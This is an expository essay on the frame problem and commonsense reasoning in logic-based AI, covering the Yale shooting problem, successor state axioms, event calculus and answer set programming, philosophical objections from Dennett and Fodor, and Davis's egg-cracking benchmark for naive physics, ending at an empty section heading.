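The premises of McCarthy's airport example cannot express that a fact is true at one moment and false at the next. A planning program needs to represent such changes because its actions are meant to cause them. McCarthy began developing a notation for change, now called the situation calculus, in 1963, and he and Hayes described it in detail in 1969.

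### Situations, fluents and actions

McCarthy and Hayes defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so a program only ever has some of the facts about it. A fluent is a fact whose truth can change from one situation to another, such as whether a door is open. An action leads from one situation to the next. If Holds(f, s) means that fluent f is true in situation s, and Result(a, s) is the situation that follows when someone does a in s, then the effect of opening a door is

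∀s (¬Holds(Locked, s) → Holds(Open, Result(OpenDoor, s))),

or "if the door is not locked, it is open after someone opens it". These expressions can be nested. Result(Shoot, Result(Wait, Result(Load, S₀))) is the situation after loading, waiting and shooting, starting from S₀.

Axioms can describe situations that never occur. McCarthy and Hayes mention a Mr Smith who is not going to accept an offer of $250 for his car, and note that axioms can still describe some of what would follow if he did. A planner needs such descriptions because it has to compare actions before taking any of them.

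McCarthy and Hayes tried the notation on a telephone call. One person looks up another's number in the phone book and dials it, and the program should prove that the two end up in conversation. The premises included that the caller had a phone book and a telephone, that the book listed the number, that the other person was at home, and that dialling the number of someone at home leads to a conversation. The conclusion did not follow, because nothing in the premises implied that the caller still had the telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. They completed the proof by adding both facts to the axiom about looking up numbers, and admitted that the additions were ad hoc.

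A formula that states such a non-effect is a frame axiom, and the frame problem is how to avoid writing one for every case. McCarthy and Hayes calculated that n actions and m fluents might require mn of them. For 100 actions and 100 fluents, that is up to 10,000 frame axioms, or 9,700 if each action changes three fluents. Variables reduce the work within each pair of action and fluent. Davis, for example, uses one axiom to state that moving a block in a toy world leaves every other block where it was. But if the blocks also have colours, moving needs a second frame axiom, and painting needs two more.

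The philosopher Daniel Dennett explains in *Cognitive Wheels* that the early robot Shakey managed with frame axioms because its surroundings had so few features. In a richer world, frame axioms would be a burden to write, and some would be false. Moving an object normally doesn't change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses this exception to show why the rule has to be a default.

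### Load, wait, shoot

The default would be that a fact stays true unless something shows that the action changed it. McCarthy proposed to formalize this with circumscription. He tried the idea on blocks that a program could move and paint, and hoped that in every minimal model the other positions and colours would stay the same. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested it on a simpler story. A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots him. Their four axioms, in slightly modernized notation, are:

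1. Holds(Alive, S₀)
2. ∀s Holds(Loaded, Result(Load, s))
3. ∀s (Holds(Loaded, s) → Ab(Alive, Shoot, s) ∧ Holds(Dead, Result(Shoot, s)))
4. ∀f, e, s (Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → Holds(f, Result(e, s)))

Ab(f, e, s) means that event e, happening in situation s, is an exception to the rule that f stays true. Under Axiom 3, shooting someone with a loaded gun kills him and is an exception to the rule that he stays alive. Axiom 4 is the default that replaces all the separate frame axioms. No axiom mentions waiting, so waiting should change nothing.

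Circumscription now looks for the models with the fewest exceptions. Among the three events in the story, at least one must be an exception. The gun is loaded after the Load event. If it is still loaded after the wait, axiom 3 makes the shot an exception to the man's staying alive. If it is not, axiom 4 makes the wait an exception to the gun's staying loaded. A model with just one of these exceptions is minimal, because removing it would violate an axiom. There are two such models:

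| Situation | The man dies | The gun unloads itself |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| Only exception | the shot ends his life | the wait unloads the gun |

A conclusion follows only if it is true in every minimal model, so the program cannot determine whether the man is alive or dead after the shot. Choosing the model with the fewest exceptions would not help, since each has one.

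Hanks and McDermott explain how a reasoner could arrive at the survival model. The reasoner starts at the end of the story and assumes that the shot was ordinary, so the man stays alive. Axiom 3, read backwards, then implies that the gun was not loaded when it went off. Since it was loaded earlier, the wait must have unloaded it. Every step is valid. A reasoner that starts at the beginning and assumes that the wait was ordinary gets the expected answer.

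This is worse than the Nixon diamond, where two rules conflict and most people would also hesitate. Here a single default rule conflicts with itself when applied to different moments, yet nobody hesitates over the answer. Giving priority to the more specific rule, which settled the penguin case, doesn't help when there is only one rule. Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes when they rewrote the theory in Reiter's default logic and in a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped develop, so the problem was not limited to circumscription.

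### Preferring late exceptions

People reason about the shooting forwards in time. Yoav Shoham turned this into a rule, chronological minimization, which prefers models in which exceptions occur as late as possible. The gun's unloading would come before the shot, so the rule excludes the model in which the gun is unloaded, leaving the one in which the man dies. Vladimir Lifschitz got a similar result with a version of circumscription that minimizes exceptions one point at a time, starting with the earliest. Kautz's *The Logic of Persistence* (1986) also answered Hanks and McDermott with a generalized form of circumscription.

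Hanks and McDermott were unimpressed by these repairs to circumscription, even though the repairs gave the right answer. They argued that the answer now came entirely from the preference for late exceptions, not from the circumscription formula, and that researchers had chosen this preference because they already knew which answer they wanted. This is a fair objection to the hope that one general principle would cover all default reasoning. It matters less to someone who only wants a correct theory of time, if the preference is correct.

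Chronological minimization can lead to unjustified conclusions. Kautz's example of persistence is a car that its owner leaves in the parking lot in the morning and later assumes is still there. Suppose the owner parks at nine, returns at five and finds the car gone. If the day consists of eight one-hour waits, the car disappeared during one of them. Chronological minimization puts the exception as late as possible, so it implies that the car was there until four and vanished in the last hour, which the owner has no grounds for believing. Plain circumscription does better here than it did with the gun. It yields eight minimal models, one for each hour, and so implies only that the car disappeared sometime during the day.

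Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, describe another case of reasoning backwards, which they call the murder mystery. Someone fires a gun at Fred and then waits, after which Fred is dead. We aren't told whether the gun was loaded. The sensible conclusion is that it was loaded and the shot killed him. But death during the wait would be a later exception than death from the shot, so chronological minimization leads to the conclusion that the gun was empty and Fred died during the wait without any cause. The rule works for predicting from a known starting point but fails when the reasoner has to explain something observed afterwards.

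### Minimizing causes instead of changes

Lifschitz proposed another repair in 1987. His theory lists causal laws, for example that loading causes the gun to be loaded and that shooting causes Fred's death if the gun is loaded. A fluent keeps its value unless an action causes it to change. Circumscription then keeps the list of causal laws as short as the axioms allow, instead of minimizing the changes themselves.

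In Hanks and McDermott's theory, Fred's survival avoided one exception, which offset the exception of the gun unloading itself. Here his survival doesn't shorten the list, because the law that a loaded gun kills is on it whether or not anybody dies. For the gun to unload itself, the list would need an extra law that waiting unloads guns. No axiom requires this law, so circumscription leaves it out and Fred dies. The theory also gives the right answer to the murder mystery, because an empty gun would require an extra law that waiting kills people.

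The stolen car is still a problem. If waiting is the only action on record, the theory can explain the empty parking space only with a law that waiting makes parked cars disappear. That law would apply to every wait, so the car would have vanished in the first hour. The theory doesn't include the fact that thieves exist and can act without the owner noticing, and a better principle of minimization cannot supply it. Somebody has to add theft as a possible event and allow for unrecorded events.

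### Reiter's successor state axioms

Several researchers gave up minimization for this purpose and returned to classical logic. They observed that the axioms about effects usually have such a regular form that a simple procedure can work out what else is needed. If entering is the only way to come to be in a room, then anyone who was outside before and is inside now must have entered. Lifschitz credits this approach, called explanation closure, to Andrew Haas, Lenhart Schubert and Reiter. Reiter gave it its best-known form in 1991, with one axiom for each fluent F. For any action a that is possible in s,

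Holds(F, Result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (Holds(F, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)).

Here γ⁺ stands for all the conditions under which a makes F true, and γ⁻ for all those under which it makes F false. In words, F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. This is a successor state axiom. If firing the gun empties it, which Hanks and McDermott's axioms do not mention, the axiom for "loaded" is

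Holds(Loaded, Result(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ (Holds(Loaded, s) ∧ a ≠ Shoot),

and the one for "alive" is

Holds(Alive, Result(a, s)) ↔ Holds(Alive, s) ∧ ¬(a = Shoot ∧ Holds(Loaded, s)).

The axiom for "alive" has no γ⁺, since no action in the story brings the dead back to life.

A program can answer questions about the end of a story by translating them, one action at a time, into questions about its beginning. Fred is alive after the shot only if, just before it, he was alive and the gun was not loaded. Waiting is neither loading nor shooting, so the gun was unloaded after the wait only if it was unloaded before the wait. But the wait came immediately after the Load event, which left the gun loaded, so Fred is not alive. Every step is ordinary deduction, and there is no model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait.

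For 100 fluents and 100 actions, the theory needs 100 successor state axioms and another 100 that specify when each action is possible. It also needs axioms specifying that different names refer to different actions, since the argument about waiting depends on Wait ≠ Load and Wait ≠ Shoot. This takes 4,950 inequalities, one for each pair of actions, but a program can generate them.

The axioms also help with the stolen car. If driving and stealing are the only actions that remove a parked car, the successor state axiom entails that somebody drove the missing car away or stole it, without implying when. This works only if the axioms leave the sequence of events open. An added axiom that nothing happened all day except waiting would contradict the observation that the car is gone.

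Reiter's method requires γ⁺ and γ⁻ to be complete. Suppose someone later remembers that dropping a gun in a river also makes it unusable, and adds an axiom that it is then no longer loaded. The old axiom implies that a loaded gun stays loaded through any action except shooting, so the two contradict each other and someone has to rewrite the old one. The method makes the reasoning monotonic by leaving such revisions to the author of the axioms. This works well for a machine with a fixed set of controls, but poorly for everyday life, where nobody can list everything that might stop a gun from firing.

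### Persistence in running programs

The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, replaces the branching situations with a single time line. The programmer states which events happen and when, and which fluents each kind of event initiates (makes true) or terminates (makes false). One general rule covers persistence:

HoldsAt(f, t) if Happens(e, t₀) and t₀ < t and Initiates(e, f, t₀) and not Clipped(t₀, f, t),

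where Clipped(t₀, f, t) means that some event between t₀ and t terminates f. Negation as failure can handle the last condition. To decide whether the gun is loaded when it is fired, the program finds the Load event, searches for a later event that terminates "loaded", finds none, and concludes that the gun is loaded. It decides what happened and what causes what before it applies the rule of persistence, so it cannot invent an unloading in order to save Fred.

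Event-calculus programs for both stories are available on the SWI-Prolog website. The shooting program treats its story as a problem of deduction, with an added rule that firing the gun unloads it. The stolen car program treats its story as a problem of abduction, searching for assumptions that would explain the observations. This division is right because the owner of the missing car needs an explanation, and predicting from the morning's facts would only lead to the conclusion that the car is still there.

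Answer set programming expresses persistence as a default. A program in this style is a list of rules, and a solver computes its answer sets, which correspond to the extensions of Reiter's default logic. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, illustrates it with a room that contains Alice but not Bob, until Bob enters. Three rules are enough:

- in₁(x) if enter(x)
- in₁(x) if in₀(x) and not ¬in₁(x)
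- ¬in₁(x) if ¬in₀(x) and not in₁(x)

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the times before and after the action. The symbol ¬ means that something is false, while "not" means only that the program cannot derive it. So Alice is in the room afterwards if she was there before and the program cannot derive that she left. The solver clingo returns a single answer set, in which both Alice and Bob are in the room.

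Reiter had proposed this default in 1980, but nobody tried it on a specific problem for years, and the Yale shooting made it look hopeless. Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott never tested it. Their default-logic version kept the Ab predicate and used a default that minimized exceptions. Reiter's default works if the effects of actions are also written as rules, because a program can use a rule in only one direction. A classical prover can infer from "if the gun is loaded, the shot kills Fred" that the gun was empty if Fred survived, but a rule does not allow that inference. No other rule could empty the gun during the wait, so Fred dies in the only answer set.

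By 2001 engineers had put the default to practical use in the RCS Advisor, a program for the Space Shuttle's Reaction Control System, which manoeuvred the shuttle in space. The program checked whether the crew could still carry out a manoeuvre after several parts had failed. Under one of its rules, the signal on a wire stays the same unless the program can derive otherwise. The RCS Advisor was a success for logical reasoning about change, but the engineers knew every switch and wire in the system.

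### Effects that nobody listed

The designers of the RCS Advisor could have used explanation closure, but according to Lifschitz, they chose the default because of indirect effects. Flipping a switch directly changes only its position. The other effects follow from rules about how the system is wired. The ramification problem is how to derive such indirect effects without listing them under every action.

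Everyday actions have many indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard. The axiom about moving things covers only the cup, but a general rule adds that whatever is in a container is where the container is. Once the cup is on the table, the spoon can no longer be both in the cup and in the cupboard, so one of those facts must change. Either change is a single exception to persistence, so plain circumscription again leaves two models. In one the spoon travels with the cup, and in the other it slips out and stays in the cupboard.

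Answer set programming gets this right for the same reason as before. The rule about containers can derive the spoon's new location from the cup's, but it cannot work in reverse to conclude that the spoon has left the cup. Successor state axioms can also handle the case if the author adds to the location axiom that a thing moves when anyone moves a container it is in. The author then has to work out the indirect effects in advance, including that moving a trolley moves the tray on it and the cup on the tray. For a spacecraft's wiring, the author would have to trace every circuit by hand.

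A reasoner can also go wrong by ignoring indirect effects. An early planning method assumed that an action changes only what its definition lists. Dennett objects that, under this assumption, carrying a plate of turkey to the table leaves the turkey in the kitchen. The definition of carrying can be extended to cover whatever is on the plate, but he doubts that the need for such fixes would ever end.

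### Dennett's robots

According to the encyclopedia, the technical frame problem is "more-or-less solved". Solutions have had to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. In all of them, though, someone has already chosen the fluents and worked out what affects them. Philosophers asked how a reasoner could do this for itself.

Dennett introduces the frame problem with three imaginary robots. R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but does not infer that the bomb will come out with the battery, and is blown up. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off when R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The next model,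 R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore.

R1 has a ramification problem, which the methods above could solve with a rule that things on a wagon move with it. R1D1 and R2D1 can work out what follows from what, but not in time. Dennett argues that better knowledge would not help them. Even if R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect of its action, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon, it would still have to find that item among countless others, such as the chance that the wheels will squeak. Axioms about relevance do not help a system that derives whatever it can. As Marvin Minsky had pointed out, the system would still produce all the unwanted theorems, and would add statements about their irrelevance.

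Some researchers thought philosophers had borrowed the name "frame problem" for a different problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original difficulty. Dennett admitted appropriating the term, but suspected that solutions to the narrow problem moved the real difficulty elsewhere. The successor state axiom for "loaded" supports him to some extent. It is short because its author has already decided that only loading and shooting affect whether a gun is loaded.

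### Fodor's objection and the replies

The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew a much stronger conclusion. In 1983 he asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-examine when the robot acts. He compared forming beliefs to confirming a scientific theory, where evidence from any field may be relevant. If that is right, the beliefs relevant to an action can't be specified in advance. A program that checks every belief will take too long, as R1D1 did, and one that checks a fixed selection will eventually miss a belief that matters. Fodor saw this as a fundamental barrier to explaining general thought as computation, though not to explaining specialized abilities that use only a limited kind of information.

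Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on, so turning the refrigerator off changes a property of every particle in the universe. Logic can express this in one short axiom. Most facts persist only under a sensible choice of fluents, and logic does not determine which choice is sensible. The people who write a knowledge base have to decide, so the example is a reason to choose the vocabulary carefully, not an argument that programs cannot reason about change.

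McDermott, who later rejected the whole logical programme, answered the main objection in two ways. He noted that most AI programs "let sleeping dogs lie", updating the facts that an action is known to change and ignoring the rest. This makes updating fast, but it does not identify which facts need to change, and a robot that follows it may forget the spoon. He also argued that people often overlook consequences, as novice chess players do, so a machine could match them without finding everything relevant. Fodor replied that a program must still draw a line between what it considers and what it ignores, and that this does not settle where.

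Fodor's reply is correct, but it weakens his case. The original claim was that no computation could do the job. If a fallible method is enough, the remaining objection is that nobody had yet described a good enough one, which is a problem for research. Web search engines also show that a program can use a huge store of information without reading all of it. They can find the pages that mention both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions in a fraction of a second because they have indexed the words beforehand. As the encyclopedia notes, however, the user has already decided that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

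Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars suggested a design, drawing on Baars's theory of consciousness, in which no central process decides what is relevant. Many specialized processes run in parallel, each checking for information relevant to its own task, and they post their contributions to a shared workspace that all of them can read. R2D1 would then not need to consider the colour of the walls in order to dismiss it, because no process would post it. But each process must still detect what is relevant to its task, and an unusual problem may need a connection that none of them was built to make.

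Hubert Dreyfus and Michael Wheeler, who drew on Martin Heidegger's philosophy, accepted much of the objection and attributed the problem to the underlying view of the mind. Dreyfus argued that a program which uses rules to decide what matters in a context must first identify the context, which requires determining which features matter, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because they are already familiar with how things behave and do not consult stored sentences about it. He did not explain how this familiarity picks out what is relevant in a new case. Even if he was right, his argument counts more against reasoning from stored sentences than against computation in general.

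GPT-4 passed the common-sense test by Hendrycks and colleagues without being told what knowledge each question required. Since GPT-4 is a computer program, at least some computations can find and use the everyday knowledge relevant to many kinds of questions. Answering a short question is easier than keeping track of a changing world, and the test does not explain how the model selects the relevant knowledge. But the result makes a general barrier of the kind Fodor described much less plausible. It offers less support for the logical approach, because GPT-4 does not work by proving theorems from stored axioms, and a prover with a large knowledge base still depends on selecting the relevant axioms.

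## Cracking an egg: writing everyday physics as axioms

The only thing that matters about the gun in the Yale shooting problem is whether it is loaded. With most everyday objects, shape, weight and material also affect what happens. In 1978 Patrick Hayes, who had helped McCarthy develop the situation calculus, proposed in his "Naive Physics Manifesto" to write down what ordinary people know about such things. He called this knowledge naive physics.

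### Hayes's plan and his theory of liquids

Hayes wanted researchers to stop working on toy worlds. His theory would cover the whole range of everyday physical phenomena in reasonable detail, use one formal framework, and include many facts about each concept. It needed many facts because a formal symbol gets its meaning from the axioms that contain it. If the only axiom about cups were that they can hold liquid, "cup" could also mean a bathtub.

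He also asked researchers to put off writing programs until the theory was largely complete, because he feared that shortcuts taken to make a program run would distort the representation. He proposed that a committee divide the subject into clusters of closely connected concepts, such as support or measuring scales, and meet from time to time to fit the parts together.

Hayes worked out the cluster on liquids himself. Liquids are awkward for logic because a formula has to refer to definite things, while liquids merge, divide and change shape. A river is still the same river after all its water has flowed out to sea, and a cupful of water tipped into it soon can't be found. Hayes therefore allowed a liquid to be identified either as whatever fills a certain place or as a particular quantity that may go anywhere.

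He described change using histories instead of situations. A history is a bounded piece of space-time, such as the inside of a bathtub from when someone turns on the tap until the tub overflows. Davis describes it equivalently as a function that gives a region of space for each moment in an interval. Unlike a situation, which covers the whole universe, a history covers only the place where something is happening. Filling the bath cannot affect the car in the garage unless the two histories touch, so nobody has to write a frame axiom about the car. However, the reasoner has to work out which histories touch, which can be difficult.

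One of Hayes's results is that if water flows into a closed bathtub, the tub will eventually overflow. Water enters and none leaves, so the amount in the tub grows. The tub can hold only so much, so the water eventually reaches the rim and spills over. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the tub or the exact rate of flow, but it must exclude a flow that dwindles so fast that the tub never fills. It also requires that the relevant histories exist. Logic does not guarantee this, so, as Davis notes, the author must add axioms that posit "all the histories that you will need".

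Many people admired the manifesto, but the committee never met. By the late 1990s perhaps a dozen researchers had done the kind of work Hayes wanted.

### The egg and the bowl

*Problem Page*, by Miller and Morgenstern, collects challenges that are harder than toy problems but much smaller than Hayes's whole programme. Davis contributed one in September 1997 that became a benchmark. In it, a cook strikes a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, and the shell cracks in half. The cook holds the egg over the bowl and pulls the halves apart with their fingers, and the contents fall gently in. The bowl then contains all of the egg's contents, with the yolk unbroken, and the cook is holding two pieces of shell.

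A program could get this story right with a single axiom that cracking an egg over a bowl puts its contents in the bowl. To prevent this, Davis added variants, each of which asks what would happen if one detail were different. They include the following:

| Change to the story | Likely result | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| The egg meets the bowl very slowly | The shell stays whole | Cracking takes a minimum force |
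| The bowl is made of loose-leaf paper | The bowl bends and the egg survives | Which of two objects gives way |
| The bowl is upside down | The contents run down the outside | Which way up a container must be |
| The bowl is smaller than the egg | The contents overflow | How volumes compare |
| The egg is hard-boiled | The shell cracks but nothing pours out | What cooking does to an egg |
| The cook uses a coconut | The bowl may break first | How strong the materials are |

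Miller and Morgenstern require an acceptable solution to handle a wide range of variants and to contain a core that other problems can reuse. McCarthy called the ability to absorb such variations elaboration tolerance. Miller and Morgenstern also advise anyone who finds a solution without difficulty to be suspicious of it. Davis thought that researchers could solve very few of the problems on the page without considerable simplification, and he did not include the egg problem in the two exceptions he named.

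The methods developed for the frame problem are not well suited to cracking an egg. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* lists the conditions under which researchers largely understand reasoning about action: events happen one at a time, only the states before and after them matter, every change results from an event, the outcome is fully determined, there is a single actor, and all the relevant facts are known. But a cook has to ease the shell apart without tearing the yolk, so what happens during the action matters. And nothing a cook could observe about an egg determines exactly where it will crack.

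### Three formalizations and a later one

Vladimir Lifschitz presented a formalization in 1998, Leora Morgenstern published one in 2001, and Murray Shanahan published another in 2004. All three used action calculi, a family of logics that includes the situation calculus and the event calculus, which Shanahan chose. In her abstract on PhilArchive, Morgenstern calls her axiomatization "mid-sized", meaning larger than the Yale shooting problem but much smaller than Cyc, the largest hand-built knowledge base.

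In *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, Shanahan complains that most logical AI research consists of inventing new logics and studying their properties, with little effort to show that anyone can use them to formalize common sense. He also asks how a robot's interaction with the world might ground the symbols, so that more than the author's intention would connect "egg" to actual eggs.

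All three solutions covered the cook's basic procedure, but Johnston and Williams (2007), in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, found them brittle on variants of the story. They also report that Morgenstern had difficulty describing in logic how the liquid moves from the egg to the bowl. Johnston and Williams were promoting a rival method, but their complaint is plausible, because an action calculus describes an action mainly by its results, and handling the variants requires explaining why those results occur.

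In *Image Schema Combinations and Complex Events* (2019), Hedblom, Kutz and colleagues criticized the earlier axiomatizations as long, complex and too detailed to match human thinking. They built their own from image schemas, general patterns such as support, containment and blockage that cognitive scientists believe infants learn from moving and handling things. In their version, a new scene begins whenever the pattern changes, so dropping an egg on the ground takes five scenes and cracking one into a bowl takes ten.

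Their formula for dropping an egg has three parts. With names in place of its variables, and U for "until", they are:

1. Support(hand, egg) U (¬Contact(hand, egg) ∧ (OnPathTo(egg, ground) U Blocked(egg, ground)))
2. At all future times, if the ground blocks the egg, has never blocked it before, and the egg was earlier on a path to the ground, then Splitting(egg), and from then on Support(ground, egg).
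3. At all future times, Support(hand, egg) → Contact(hand, egg)

Part 1 implies that at some moment the egg is no longer in contact with the hand, so by part 3 the hand is not supporting it then. Part 1 also implies that the egg stays on a path to the ground until the ground blocks it. If this is the first time the ground has blocked it, part 2 applies, so the egg splits and comes to rest on the ground. That condition does not follow from the other parts, so a prover would need the further fact that nobody had dropped this egg before.

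This inference is valid but shallow. Part 2 already contains the conclusion that the egg splits, and nothing connects the splitting to a thin shell or a hard floor. The published formula has a variable for any object where this version has "egg", so read literally it implies that a dropped rubber ball splits too. It also implies that the ground supports the egg forever, so nobody can ever clean it up. Hedblom and colleagues acknowledge that both of their scenarios cover only the ideal case, and discuss force as an unsolved problem. Without an account of force, the formula cannot explain why a gentle tap leaves the shell whole.

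### Choosing a level of detail

Someone who formalizes cooking has to decide how finely to describe it. Davis and Marcus give the example of a person who may, at the same moment, be getting to know their partner's parents, cooking dinner for four, making pasta primavera, chopping a zucchini, and lowering a knife through its centre at about a foot per second. Axioms for any one of these levels are manageable, but events at one level can affect another. If the knife slices off the cook's finger, for example, that may also spoil the evening with the parents. Davis and Marcus considered reasoning across such levels substantially unsolved.

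The same choice arises within a single level. One problem on Miller and Morgenstern's page is whether rolling cookie dough thinner yields more cookies. An author could write that it does as an axiom, or derive it from more general ones. Rolling does not change the volume of the dough, and volume is area times average thickness, so halving the thickness doubles the area, and more cutter shapes usually fit into a larger area. The general axioms also explain why a tin of paint covers a small wall more thickly than a large one. But they take longer to use, and they contain concepts such as average thickness that a seven-year-old may not have.

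Leaving out detail can make a theory very powerful within its limits. In Davis's theory of cutting, a blade destroys whatever material it passes through, and if this leaves the target in separate pieces, each piece becomes a new object. From this he proved that a blade that starts outside an object cannot carve a purely internal cavity in it. The theory also implies that a cookie cutter with a gap in its outline will not separate a cookie from the middle of the dough. But the theory omits forces, so it lets a sponge cut as well as a knife. Deciding whether a knife can cut a frozen loaf would require combining this theory with another, and Davis reports only limited success in combining models.

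### What "in" means

Ordinary words are poor predicates because their meaning shifts with context. Davis gives four uses of "in": the soup is in the bowl, Boise is in Idaho, the reflection is in the mirror, and there is a crack in the bowl. Suppose a single predicate, In, covers all four, with the rule that whatever is in a container moves with it. This rule works for the soup and arguably for the crack, but not for the reflection, which depends on where the viewer stands. A second rule, that emptying a container removes whatever is in it, works for the soup but not for the crack.

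The author can introduce In₁, In₂ and so on, but each predicate still needs a definition, preferably a geometric one, and somebody has to choose the right predicate for every sentence. Hayes once spent two hours debating whether a picture hanging on the wall of a room is in the room. The answer matters to a program only if some inference depends on it, for example whether emptying the room includes taking down the picture.

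Hedblom and colleagues offer two rival definitions of even "contact". Two things are in contact if they meet only at their boundaries, under the first definition, or if they are not completely disconnected, under the second. The first suits an egg resting on a table. Under the second, a yolk is in contact with the egg it is part of, which causes a problem only if an axiom implies that things in contact can be pulled apart without breaking either.

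### Shape and material

According to Davis, three-dimensional Euclidean geometry can in principle define any spatial relation that common sense requires, but reasoning in full geometry is too slow to be practical. Graphics programs are fast because they work with exact shapes, which everyday descriptions rarely supply. For example, the Mona Lisa story does not include the floor plan of the Louvre, and readers can follow it without one.

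The most studied compromise, the Region Connection Calculus, assigns any two regions exactly one of eight relations, such as disconnected, overlapping, or one inside the other. A program can combine these relations by looking them up in a table. On Tuesday morning the Mona Lisa is disconnected from the Louvre, and the Salon Carré is part of the Louvre, so the painting is disconnected from the Salon Carré.

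Davis tried the calculus on a passage from a biology textbook in which a lake's water level falls and leaves two lakes with separate populations of fish. He wanted to prove that fish from different populations can never meet. His main premises are that different lakes are always disconnected, that every fish is always inside some lake, and that lakes and fish move continuously. To change lakes, a fish would at some moment have to be partly or wholly outside both, which contradicts the premises. The proof uses eight premises, as well as axioms about continuous motion that he omits.

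He admits that the premise about fish always being in a lake is "something of a cheat", because fish can leave the water, though they soon die. The proof also covers only the original fish, not their descendants, and many fish breed without touching. He estimates that an adequate proof of this point, which a reader understands from one sentence, would be four or five times as long.

Materials cause similar trouble. In a problem that Hayes called the "Cruel and Unusual Yale Shooting Problem", the victim is a turkey named Fred, and the weapon may be a loaded gun, a red-hot branding iron or an earthenware crucible of volatile poison. Before anyone uses the weapon, something happens to it, such as being locked in a safe for two years, dipped in a bucket of water or put in a ten-ton stamping mill. The default that facts persist unless an event changes them works reasonably well for the gun in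 the safe, but it implies that the branding iron is still red-hot two years later. Avoiding this error requires axioms about how hot things cool, and the poison requires more axioms about evaporation. The full problem has six such events, which makes eighteen cases with the three weapons, and most people can answer nearly all of them immediately.

### Using the axioms again

Hayes's plan depended on reusable axioms, and some axioms are reusable. Davis formalized a plan for moving a collection of small objects by loading them into an open box and carrying it upright, and reports that inferences about boxes with lids, boxes with small holes, and trays can reuse much of the same knowledge. *Pouring Liquids* (Davis 2010) shows in first-order logic that liquid can be poured from one container into another, given only qualitative information about the containers' shapes and motions. This is close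 to what Morgenstern had found difficult.

But theories written for different problems often rely on incompatible simplifications. *Radically Incomplete Reasoning about Containers*, for example, includes an axiom that if nobody is handling anything and nothing is falling, then no object moves except the agent. The paper acknowledges that this is not true in general, and keeps the axiom consistent with Newton's laws by assuming that the agent cautiously avoids actions that would violate it. That is reasonable for someone putting toys in a box, but if another author adds a theory of ball games, the combined axioms become contradictory when a ball rolls across the floor on its own.

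Everyday physics also needs an isolation assumption, that nothing outside the description will interfere. Davis points out that nobody could predict what a tower of blocks will do without assuming that no meteor or SWAT team will burst in. Whoever writes the axioms has to state this assumption again for each problem, because what counts as interference in one problem may be the subject of the next.

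### Simulating the egg instead

Johnston and Williams avoided many of these difficulties by simulating the egg. Their program, Slick, represents an eggshell as 60 points connected by 90 links, each of which snaps if it stretches too far. At each small time step, the program applies rules for momentum, gravity, rigidity and so on. When the simulated egg hits a table, some links snap and a crack runs along the shell, although the program has no axiom about cracks. Many of Davis's variants require only a change of settings, such as a stiffer shell, a smaller bowl or a slower blow.

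Mistakes were easy to find because the programmers could watch the results. When an egg slid across the floor without stopping, they realized they had forgotten friction. The most tedious part was adjusting the settings until the egg cracked at a believable height. Simulation clearly suits the egg problem better, but Johnston and Williams had no standard measure of elaboration tolerance, so their claim that logic takes far more work rests on their own experience of both methods.

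Simulation does much worse when information is missing. Davis describes a closed can, half full of sand, being shaken up and down. A logical reasoner can infer directly that the sand stays inside, because matter does not pass through the walls of a closed container. A simulator needs the position of every grain, the exact motion of the can and a record of every collision, and its answer holds only for that one case. The lake passage is even harder for a simulator because it applies to any creature that cannot travel far over land. It would have to try a large sample of creatures to reach a conclusion that a reader draws immediately.

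### Which parts of common sense researchers can write down

Davis's 2017 survey assesses each domain needed to understand the passages about the Mona Lisa and the lake:

| Domain | How well researchers could represent it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Close to solved | The theft happened between Sunday night and Tuesday morning |
| Space | Considerable work, much unknown | One lake can become two |
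| Physics | Considerable work, much unknown | A painting cannot leave a wall by itself |
| Folk psychology | Considerable work, much unknown | The curators hope to recover the painting |
| Biology | Little known | Animals must come close together to breed |
| Social institutions | Little known | A museum can own a painting |
| Facts about language | Little known | A word can be formed from two foreign words |

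Time is easier because most inferences about it reduce to a few inequalities. Davis and Marcus give the example of Mozart, who was born before Beethoven and died younger. Each man's date of death is his date of birth plus his age at death, and both numbers are smaller for Mozart, so he died first. Space has no comparably simple method, and even restricted spatial languages are usually intractable. The 2019 work on image schemas made little difference in physics because it left force unresolved.

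Knowledge and belief are the best-understood part of folk psychology, but the basic problem of which consequences of their beliefs people notice is still unsolved. If a theory assumes they notice every consequence, it makes them impossibly good reasoners. If it assumes nothing about what they notice, someone might know that Paris is in France and London is in England without knowing that London is in England and Paris is in France. Any compromise has to allow people to miss some obvious step, and nobody has found a principled way to decide which.

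### McDermott's critique

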